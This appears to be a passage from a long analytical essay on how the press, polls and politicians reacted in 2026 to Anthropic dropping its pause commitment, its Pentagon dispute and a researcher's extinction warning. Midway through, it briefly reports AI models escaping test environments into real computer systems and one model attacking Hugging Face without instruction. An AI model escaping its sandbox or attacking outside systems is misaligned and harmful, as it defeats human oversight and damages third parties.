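Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. More powerful models are available before longer laboratory studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but an ambiguous result makes a weak case for action. It added that policymakers in Washington now cared more about competitiveness, and that a single company could not meet some of the later requirements.

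Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gave a blunter account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of developing models within two years that would need protection from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do that alone, because its rivals would probably carry on and, while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous, most people would think the company was raising a false alarm. He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very burdensome requirements.

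Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objected that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on 1 April, he wrote that few critics argued Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause "are very clear". He now replied that he had meant the text was clear, not that Anthropic would never change it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he had seen few specifics about who promised what.

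Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, so in a narrow sense it broke no rule. But a promise that its maker can rewrite is least reliable when it becomes hard to keep, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it. Mowshowitz also noted that the old footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross first as long as a rival is close behind.

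According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, critics argued that this reasoning reinforces itself, because looser promises speed up development, which gives every company another reason to loosen its promises.

The defence is strongest on the direct effect of a pause. If one leading developer stops for a year and the others don't, dangerous models will probably arrive at about the same time anyway, and the company that stopped will have less influence over them. But a pause would also have been news. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action, and that releasing a model in breach of the promise would have drawn heavy scrutiny. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a release would get the same reaction. That seems right, because whether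 a company has stopped training is a yes-or-no question for a journalist to ask, while a claim that benefits outweigh risks is much harder to check.

Even so, Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organisation GovAI, ended up more positive than they began. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the risk reports.

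### A crowded week

*TIME* appears to have published the first press report, an exclusive that Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) lists as posted at 3 p.m. Eastern time on 24 February. The magazine had interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* and several technology sites followed. Other outlets, including the Canadian news channel CP24 and a local station in Colorado, carried CNN's story.

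Earlier that Tuesday or around the same time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), Hegseth gave him until Friday to drop the company's limits on military use of its Claude models or risk losing a $200 million contract and being put on what was effectively a government blacklist. The limits covered AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. They were separate from the pause commitment, and Anthropic kept them.

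| Date | The policy change | The Pentagon dispute and the war |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 24 February | *TIME* publishes its exclusive; Anthropic publishes the new policy | Hegseth gives Amodei a Friday deadline |
| Wednesday 25 February | CNN, Semafor and others report it | Semafor reports earlier talks about using Claude in missile defence |
| Thursday 26 February | | Amodei publicly refuses to drop the limits |
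| Friday 27 February | | President Trump says the government will cancel the contract; Hegseth announces that Anthropic will be designated a "supply chain risk" |
| Saturday 28 February | | The war on Iran begins |
| Thursday 5 March | | The Pentagon makes the designation formal |
| Monday 9 March | | Anthropic sues in two federal courts |

Some outlets suspected that Anthropic's change to its safety pledge was connected to the Hegseth news. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* stressed that the company had announced the change on the day that news broke, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* found it hard not to see a connection. CNN said it was unclear whether the two were linked. In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a segment posted by SouthGATV, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz attributed the change to Anthropic's confidence in its product.

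Hegseth's ultimatum is very unlikely to have caused the rewrite, because Karnofsky had spent a year working on it. Someone at Anthropic could still have picked the date with the dispute in mind, but there is no evidence of this, and a company trying to bury a story would be unlikely to give a national magazine an exclusive interview.

### Was the story crowded out?

There appears to be no published count comparing coverage of the policy change with coverage of the Pentagon dispute. The claim that the dispute drew coverage away from the policy change is therefore an inference from headlines, placement and timing.

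The headlines show that the press covered the change and described it bluntly. *TIME*, the *Wall Street Journal*, CNN, Semafor, Engadget, Gizmodo and PC Gamer used the verbs "drops", "dials back", "ditches", "eases", "weakens", "rolls back" and "ditches" again. The CNN, Engadget and Gizmodo headlines also mentioned the Pentagon or the army. People who saw only those three could easily have thought that Anthropic was giving in to Hegseth, when it refused him that same week. The sample isn't random, but it suggests that the dispute changed how some outlets framed the story as well as how much coverage it got.

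The placement of coverage suggests that the dispute with the Pentagon was the bigger story. On 26 February, two days after the policy change, Bloomberg's editorial *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) dealt with the broken defence partnership. Even the Center for AI Safety, whose readers care about pause commitments more than almost anyone, put the dispute first in its next newsletter, giving it about 300 words and the policy change fewer than 200. The Center for AI Safety's *Sitemap* (2026) lists 18 issues for the year, and none has the policy change in its title.

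Mowshowitz, who writes about AI several times a week, did not publish his full analysis for five weeks. The Pentagon dispute may have kept him busy, but a long article can also be delayed for ordinary reasons.

However, the policy change might have dropped out of the news almost as quickly in a week with no competing stories, because it was a single event. The dispute produced a deadline, a refusal, a presidential post, a blacklisting and two lawsuits within a fortnight, and each gave reporters a new reason to write about it.

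The war is an even weaker explanation for the first round of coverage. It began four days after the *TIME* exclusive, so it could only have reduced the follow-up. It certainly competed with the dispute for attention. Häggström complained in *The U.S. Department of War's war on Anthropic* that mainstream media treated Iran as that week's biggest story when the clash with Anthropic might matter more.

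The dispute may have increased coverage of the policy story at first. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were more likely to cover a disaster just after covering a similar one, and on 25 February an editor already interested in Anthropic had a reason to run a second article about it. Most plausibly, the dispute increased coverage of the policy story for a day or two and then reduced follow-up coverage. Daily article counts for both stories would help to test this, ideally alongside counts for a similar company decision made in a quieter week.

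### Other reasons it may have faded

Reporters were able to explain the policy even though it is technical. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West summed up the old pledge in a sentence: if the company believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, it "would stop building them". It was harder to determine whether the footnote had already made the promise conditional, because that required comparing several versions of a long document. Few general reporters were likely to do so for a second article.

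The lack of a visible victim probably mattered more. In 2024, Vox could show readers what Daniel Kokotajlo had risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Nobody lost money or a job when Anthropic changed its policy, and any harm would come from a future model. Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, resigned that month, but before the announcement. The Pentagon story had two opposing sides and a deadline. It also had surprising allies, such as Jack Shanahan, who once led the military's Project Maven and said publicly that he sympathised with Anthropic, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

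The change did not greatly surprise people who followed the company closely. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic's weakening of its commitments "was expected to happen". In May 2025, a critic had already published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, and that month the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. CNN, writing for a general audience, called the February announcement surprising. If close followers already doubted the promise, the people best able to organise a protest had the least reason to be shocked.

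The evidence is mixed on whether reporters accepted the company's account. Their headlines were harsh, but much of their explanation came from one executive, Kaplan. CNN, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* all used his remark to *TIME* about competitors "blazing ahead". Engadget and Futurism quoted another part of the same interview. These five follow-up stories thus gave readers one source's reasoning, and the claim that a lone pause was futile left readers with little to ask. Reporters could have asked what evidence would now make Anthropic stop, or how it would prove that a rival was close behind.

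Anthropic also looked good that month. In *Narrative Risk in the AI Era* (Sengupta, 2026), a public-relations firm rated 24 per cent of the dispute's coverage positive towards Anthropic and 10 per cent negative, with much of the praise for its refusal to give in. The pause commitment was not among the firm's five main themes, as one would expect in an analysis of the dispute. But the figures fit what Iyengar and colleagues called priming. People who had just spent a fortnight hearing about surveillance and autonomous weapons would tend to judge Anthropic on those issues, where it was the more careful company.

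### Responses in the following weeks

There is little sign that any legislator, investor or large customer demanded an explanation for the withdrawal. Regulators also had no obvious way to intervene. Anthropic complies with laws such as California's SB 53 through separate documents, so the pause commitment had remained voluntary. Anthropic's board could approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company had set up to help oversee it. The July version of the policy lists four revisions after February.

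The Pentagon was a more urgent concern for investors. Hegseth had said that no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, are defence contractors. Legal scholars said, however, that the Pentagon had no power to stop them from investing.

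Customers moved towards Anthropic, and Claude reached the top of the iPhone download chart. The Center for AI Safety reported more than a million new users a day. OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, faced a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions. It amended the contract to prohibit domestic surveillance, although sceptics thought the wording left gaps. A California judge temporarily blocked the designation of Anthropic in late March. Best Practice AI shows that the *New York Times* and *MIT Technology Review* were still following the case.

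Consumers and a court responded to the dispute within about a month, but criticism of Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment stayed mostly in newsletters and forums. The withdrawal drew wider attention again in November, when a public statement against Anthropic cited it.

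## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after only four months there. He announced it on X, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. About 36 hours later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the resulting views on X at 142 million. More senior people had given much the same warning since 2023, but none had drawn nearly as many views. Coxon published no leaked documents and did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule, so it isn't obvious why so many people paid attention.

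### How the post spread

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He thought both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported his view that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful.

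His most quoted line was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Because this is a claim about what researchers believe, reporters can check it, unlike a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Less than an hour and a half later, a senior colleague publicly confirmed that the people building AI have this fear.

That colleague was Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who had once assured a sceptic that the company's conditions for a pause were very clear. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for getting a superintelligence to act as people intend. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior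 employees tended to be more worried. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

News reports give different dates for Coxon's post. Nolan says Monday. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’* (Gilmour, 2026) gives Tuesday in its text but includes a copy of the post dated 9 September. The number in the post's web address on X encodes the time of posting, which was 8:04 pm Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, or 12:04 am on 9 September in Coordinated Universal Time. Both of Gilmour's dates are therefore right, and Monday is wrong.

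The same method gives times for the early replies:

| Eastern time | Who posted | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8:04 pm | Jacob Coxon | His resignation |
| 9:10 pm | Jon Favreau, former speechwriter for Barack Obama | "Concerning!" |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger | Coxon is correct; the risk is above 10 per cent |
| 10:19 pm | Andrew Yang, former presidential candidate | Companies should change course before it is too late |
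| 10:22 pm | Bill Ackman, an investor who supports Trump | "Concerning." |
| 10:56 pm | Ted Lieu, Democratic congressman | Congress should pass the AI Kill Switch Bill |
| Wednesday, 2:18 am | Samuel Marks | AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction |
| 6:07 am | Abdul El-Sayed, Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan | The labs' incentives are a defining political question |

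Coxon had also arranged national coverage by giving the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out. By Wednesday the Associated Press, Fortune and Axios had all covered it, and someone had created a Wikipedia article about him. Interviews with Axios, *Wired* and *Time* followed.

Television news covered the story quickly. Gilmour's article, which went online at 9:40 on Wednesday morning, already used a still from CBS News as its illustration. Coxon later appeared on Fox News, where he suggested that President Trump could make a good deal on AI with China. Nobody seems to have published a count of the television minutes spent on the story, so it is much harder to judge how far it reached people who don't use X.

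Some headlines were imprecise. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, and Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. An earlier Mediaite story, which Gilmour linked to, presented these claims as a warning that AI "will" kill everyone within a decade.

By Wednesday afternoon several more members of Congress had responded. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators. Most of these politicians were pressing for things they already wanted. Lieu's bill and Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence both predated the resignation. Ted Cruz's response was more surprising, because the Texas Republican is one of the loudest voices for beating China at AI. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. In Britain,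 a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, but neither this nor the American statements put any obligation on anyone.

### A hundred million views

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether in their feed, in a search or on the author's page. It counts the same person again if they see the post again or open it on another device.

Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", which counts each view as a separate person. If the average viewer accounted for three views, 142 million views would come from about 47 million people around the world, which is still a very large audience for a resignation.

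*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation post with two earlier ones to show how unusual its reach was. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, at least 16 times Leike's total and 100 times Sharma's.

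All three authors were leaving a leading AI company over safety and wrote about it on the same platform, but almost everything else about the three cases differed. Comparing the posts is therefore not like a natural experiment, in which only one thing varies.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI | Worked on Anthropic's safeguards | Pretraining researcher |
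| Main claim | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| Prominent colleagues who stayed and agreed in public | None of note | None of note | Three |
| Models had escaped tests into real computer systems | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, that summer |
| Public opposition to data centres | Hardly measured | Becoming a majority | Well established |

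There are only three posts and at least five differences between them, so several explanations fit equally well, alone or combined. The counts also aren't quite comparable, because Sharma's covers two days, while Lichtenberg gives no period for Leike's, which had more than two years to grow. X may also have changed how it recommends posts between 2024 and 2026.

The comparison is also awkward because alarm about AI had a large audience in February, when Sharma resigned, and Sharma's post didn't reach it. That month, Fox News ran a column about a single article on AI whose apocalyptic warning was "sending shock waves".

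The size of the gap is also a poor guide to the size of its cause. Suppose that each person who sees a post leads, on average, to 0.90 further people seeing it. One initial viewer then produces this many in total:

1 + 0.90 + 0.90² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 10

If the average rises to 0.99, the total becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. A 10 per cent increase in people's readiness to pass something on has multiplied its audience by ten. Real sharing is more complicated because X's software also chooses what people see, but the arithmetic suggests that a hundredfold difference in views could come from fairly small differences in the post, the week or luck.

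### Why this warning?

The first difference Lichtenberg lists is Hubinger's reply. Companies can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled or ill informed, but this is hard when the head of alignment science agrees with him and stays in his job. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that Hubinger had made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger also gave a number, which fits in a headline better than a general fear.

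The timing counts slightly against this explanation. Favreau responded 17 minutes before Hubinger did, so the post had already reached people outside AI safety circles. Current employees had also spoken up before. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The letter drew a much smaller response. Perhaps people react more strongly when one employee says that everyone might die than when a thousand ask for tools. Hourly view counts would help to settle this, because a jump just after 9:27 pm would suggest that Hubinger's response drew the attention.

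When *Wired* asked Coxon why his statements drew attention when so many similar ones hadn't, he called it "basically a question of timing" and pointed to that summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. One of OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These break-ins partly supplied the focusing event that long-run AI risk usually lacks. They were small but real, and no one had told the models to carry them out.

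OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, may also have contributed. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, names it alongside the Hugging Face attack as a reason people outside the industry had begun to take notice. He likens the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. OpenAI was briefing reporters about the solution on the day Coxon resigned, and it also told them that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. A reader who heard that on Tuesday afternoon might well have found Coxon's talk of a race more believable by the evening.

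The incidents fit the dates better than any other explanation, because they came after Leike's and Sharma's posts and before Coxon's. But they had been public for weeks by then. The July letter came right after them, so they can't have been enough on their own.

Lichtenberg gives most space to hostility towards data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI depends on. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll he cites, 64 per cent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resent an industry may be more willing to believe the worst of it. But Sharma resigned in one of the two months when opinion was turning against data centres, and few people noticed. The pollsters also did not ask whether the people worried about their electricity bills were the same people worried about extinction, so Lichtenberg's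 case rests on the two moods occurring at the same time.

Lambert calls the response to Coxon's post "opportunistic media coordination". He suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plan beforehand and asked them to spread the post. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, was on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Some saw an organised campaign, but Lambert rejects the idea of a mass political campaign, largely because nobody involved seems to have expected such a response.

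The suspicion predated the resignation. That April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had looked into the funding of influencers who warn about AI. By then, David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Sacks was not a neutral observer, since he had recently started his own political fund to campaign on AI.

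Planning explains why a newspaper was ready on the Tuesday, but not the scale of the attention, because many planned stories get little notice. The campaigners behind the 2023 pause letter held a press launch. In February 2026 *TIME* had an exclusive on Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, and hardly anyone outside the field was still discussing it two weeks later.

Lichtenberg's "less comfortable explanation" is an availability cascade, in which a claim gains plausibility through repetition. When Favreau and Ackman, who agree on little, post the same word within 72 minutes, their followers learn that the post is worth worrying about, but neither man has added any evidence. Lichtenberg also describes the related idea of an information cascade, in which people may reasonably copy a view that enough others have visibly taken instead of relying on their own judgement. Research suggests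 that fairly arbitrary events can start this process.

A cascade seems very likely, since it is hard to see how else a post could get 100 million views overnight, but that would not explain why the attention grew around Coxon. The most plausible explanation is that the summer's break-ins had made the public more willing to listen, Hubinger's reply made the warning hard to dismiss, and copying and chance accounted for the rest. Hostility to data centres probably helped, though the evidence for this is weaker.

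### Critics of the coverage

Karl Bode, a technology journalist, thought the whole episode was a failure of the press. His main complaint in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) is that Coxon and others gave "zero evidence" for their claims and reporters repeated them anyway. He thinks talk of doomsday suits the companies because it exaggerates what their products can do, prepares the way for laws that protect them from competitors, and draws attention away from pollution, lost jobs and the weakening of American regulators.

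Bode is right that the episode produced almost no new evidence. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. Estimates like Hubinger's had been around for years. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed that the fear was sincere, but they worked at the same company and presumably talked to each other, so their views are not three independent assessments of the danger.

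But Bode also attributes to Coxon a claim he didn't make, that software has become sentient and is already considering killing people. Coxon was writing about systems he expected soon, and about companies too pressured to build them carefully. Bode emphasizes Coxon's four months at Anthropic and says less about his years at OpenAI. Bode concluded that "nothing changed" sixteen days after the post, which is early to judge legislation.

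Howard Kurtz, who covers the media for Fox News, raised similar doubts from another political direction. In *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (Kurtz, 2026), he described a flood of doomsday coverage and asked how much of it was hype. The White House also questioned the motives behind the warning. Trump was publicly playing down the danger while promoting AI as an economic priority.

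Marketing is a poor explanation for these fears, although the suspicion is reasonable on its face. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and a product that frightens its makers sounds powerful. However, Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of recklessness. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its most important product was unlikely to impress future shareholders. Axios also reported that its journalists had spoken privately over several months with dozens of people at these companies, who had sounded increasingly worried. None of this shows that the fears are justified.

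In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it would have to, because he thought companies under pressure to race end up cutting corners. Since he reported no existing misconduct, there was less that anyone could demand of Anthropic than Vox's reporting had allowed people to demand of OpenAI in 2024, when Vox had a contract it could print and OpenAI had a specific practice it could stop. Journalists following up Coxon's warning had only a forecast, which Anthropic could even endorse without changing anything it did.

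Lambert believes that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he disagrees with them. He puts the chance of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", and would rather people debated AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure or the misuse of biology. He complains that "existential risk" means very different things to different people, although he credits Hubinger for referring explicitly to everyone being killed. He also finds many employees of these companies, especially Anthropic's, out of touch. He says they work with "a religious energy", and thinks that living among people who share their assumptions distorts their forecasts.

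This stems from a technical disagreement. Many people at the companies expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, so progress keeps accelerating until people can no longer follow it. Lambert expects a "lossy" version, with real gains that are much smaller than the insiders predict. AI is superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but weak at others that research requires, including intuition and creativity. People also have to decide how a company uses its computers.

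He concedes that many of these insiders have forecast AI's abilities better than he has, which is a serious point against his position. He replies that being right about past progress doesn't guarantee being right about what comes next. That is true, but it gives little reason to prefer his forecast to theirs. Evidence can at least help resolve the disagreement about self-improvement, as companies report how much AI speeds up their research. No similar test exists for Hubinger's 10 per cent. Axios suggested that people inside a lab can use such a figure as shorthand for great uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would an engineer's odds that a plane will crash.

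### What people told pollsters

The consultancy Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after the post, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone were sincere, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

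Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

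These figures depend heavily on wording. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 voters from 29 May to 3 June, before the resignation, and found that 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely. The difference between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could truthfully answer that it is unlikely and that they are very concerned about it.

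Answers about what to do also varied with the options offered. Politico gave respondents two options, and 48 per cent said that AI was "good enough" and development should pause, while 31 per cent said it should continue for the sake of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. Politico's 48 per cent therefore probably includes many people who would accept a slowdown instead of a halt.

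### Did the post change opinion?

To measure a change, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after. Few did so about extinction, and none of those who did had asked it shortly before 8 September.

In September, Quinnipiac repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. This time, 53 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good. Quinnipiac called this "little changed", although the break-ins, the July letter and Coxon's resignation had all happened since March. Because the question is about daily life, the answers could fail to reflect any rise in fear about the distant future, but they suggest that the alarm did not affect people's general view of AI.

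YouGov also repeated its question about AI ending the human race. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the results from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The polls were more than three years apart, and concern among the whole public was already rising in 2025, so only some of the increase, if any, can be due to Coxon.

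Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in October and found increased worry that AI is moving too fast, with young adults driving growing concern about the environment and education (Park, 2026, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). The sample is strong because it comes from a panel that Pew recruits at random (Park, 2026, *Methodology*). But dissatisfaction was already high. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, nearly two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly (The Next Web, 2026, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*). In another Pew survey in late June, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to the survey firm SSRS. An increase by October could reflect anything that happened in the meantime.

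Even a question that looks the same can mislead. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 per cent of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. In July, YouGov reported 63, 24 and 2 per cent for a very similar question. That looks like a fall of eight points. But the May figures add up to 100 and the July ones to only 89, which leaves 11 per cent who presumably weren't sure. Among those who gave an answer in July, the share saying "too fast" was:

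63 ÷ 89 = 0.71

That is the same 71 per cent as in May. The apparent fall could be due entirely to whether the results included people without an opinion, and it is as large as many changes that make headlines.

None of these questions measures salience, which can differ widely from concern. In The Argument's survey, 27 per cent of voters thought AI would probably cause extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. At least 21 per cent of voters therefore thought extinction was probable but ranked two other issues above AI. Some may expect it to happen after their own deaths, or think politicians can do nothing about it. Others may simply have been agreeing with the pollster. Coxon's post could have greatly increased the share of voters who put AI among their top two issues without the September headlines showing it.

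### A growing party divide

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction from AI, with conservatives, if anything, slightly more worried. By September 2026, YouGov found that the share of liberals who were worried was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

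The Politico poll shows a smaller gap. In it, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, while 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters supported a pause. Voters for the two parties seem to disagree more about how serious the problem is than about whether there is one. The share of Trump voters who supported a pause was larger than the share of all respondents who wanted development to continue (31 per cent), so a Republican politician who favoured some restraint would have plenty of supporters.

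It is unclear why liberals changed their views and conservatives didn't. Trump's dismissal of the danger is a plausible cause, since voters often follow their own party's leaders. Liberals may also have come to distrust technology executives for reasons unrelated to extinction. Differences in news coverage are a less likely cause, since right-wing outlets had mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones.

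### Into November

The burst of attention to Coxon himself was short. The post had passed 100 million views by its first morning, and by 24 September Bode was writing about the tail end of the news cycle. The burst still lasted longer than the effect in King and colleagues' field experiment.

New events kept AI risk in the news through October and November. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and in November a public statement attacked Anthropic for abandoning its pause commitment. Reporters covering either event could assume that readers had heard of people inside AI companies who feared extinction, which they could not have assumed in February. No published series of article counts or searches seems to cover the whole autumn, so it is impossible to say how far attention had fallen by November.

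Stated concern held up better. Pew interviewed people in October, weeks after the peak, and still found more worry about the pace of AI. Polls that month showed that the public was uneasy about AI and wanted it to slow down, but they didn't show how many people would vote on the issue.

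## What governments and companies did before and after September 2026

Federal demands on AI developers mostly did not become stricter after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026, as would be expected if public attention made developers more accountable. The firmest federal action against the release of a model came in June, nearly three months before his post. The post was followed by a set of promises and a bill that one senator blocked. This comparison is rough because AI agents had also broken into outside computer systems that summer, and the companies running them often decided when the public found out.

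### State laws and industry money

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill was more than a thousand pages long, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there.

Large technology companies wanted the clause, but it failed because state officials cared about it just as much. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, softened the clause so that states regulating AI would lose some federal broadband money instead. On 1 July senators still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would have predicted a win for business,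 because few voters had heard of the clause.

The Senate was less united than the vote made it look. Cruz had just negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal collapsed when she withdrew. Once the clause was sure to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. Blackburn's objections concerned children's safety and musicians' control over their own voices, so the vote is little evidence of how senators viewed long-run risk.

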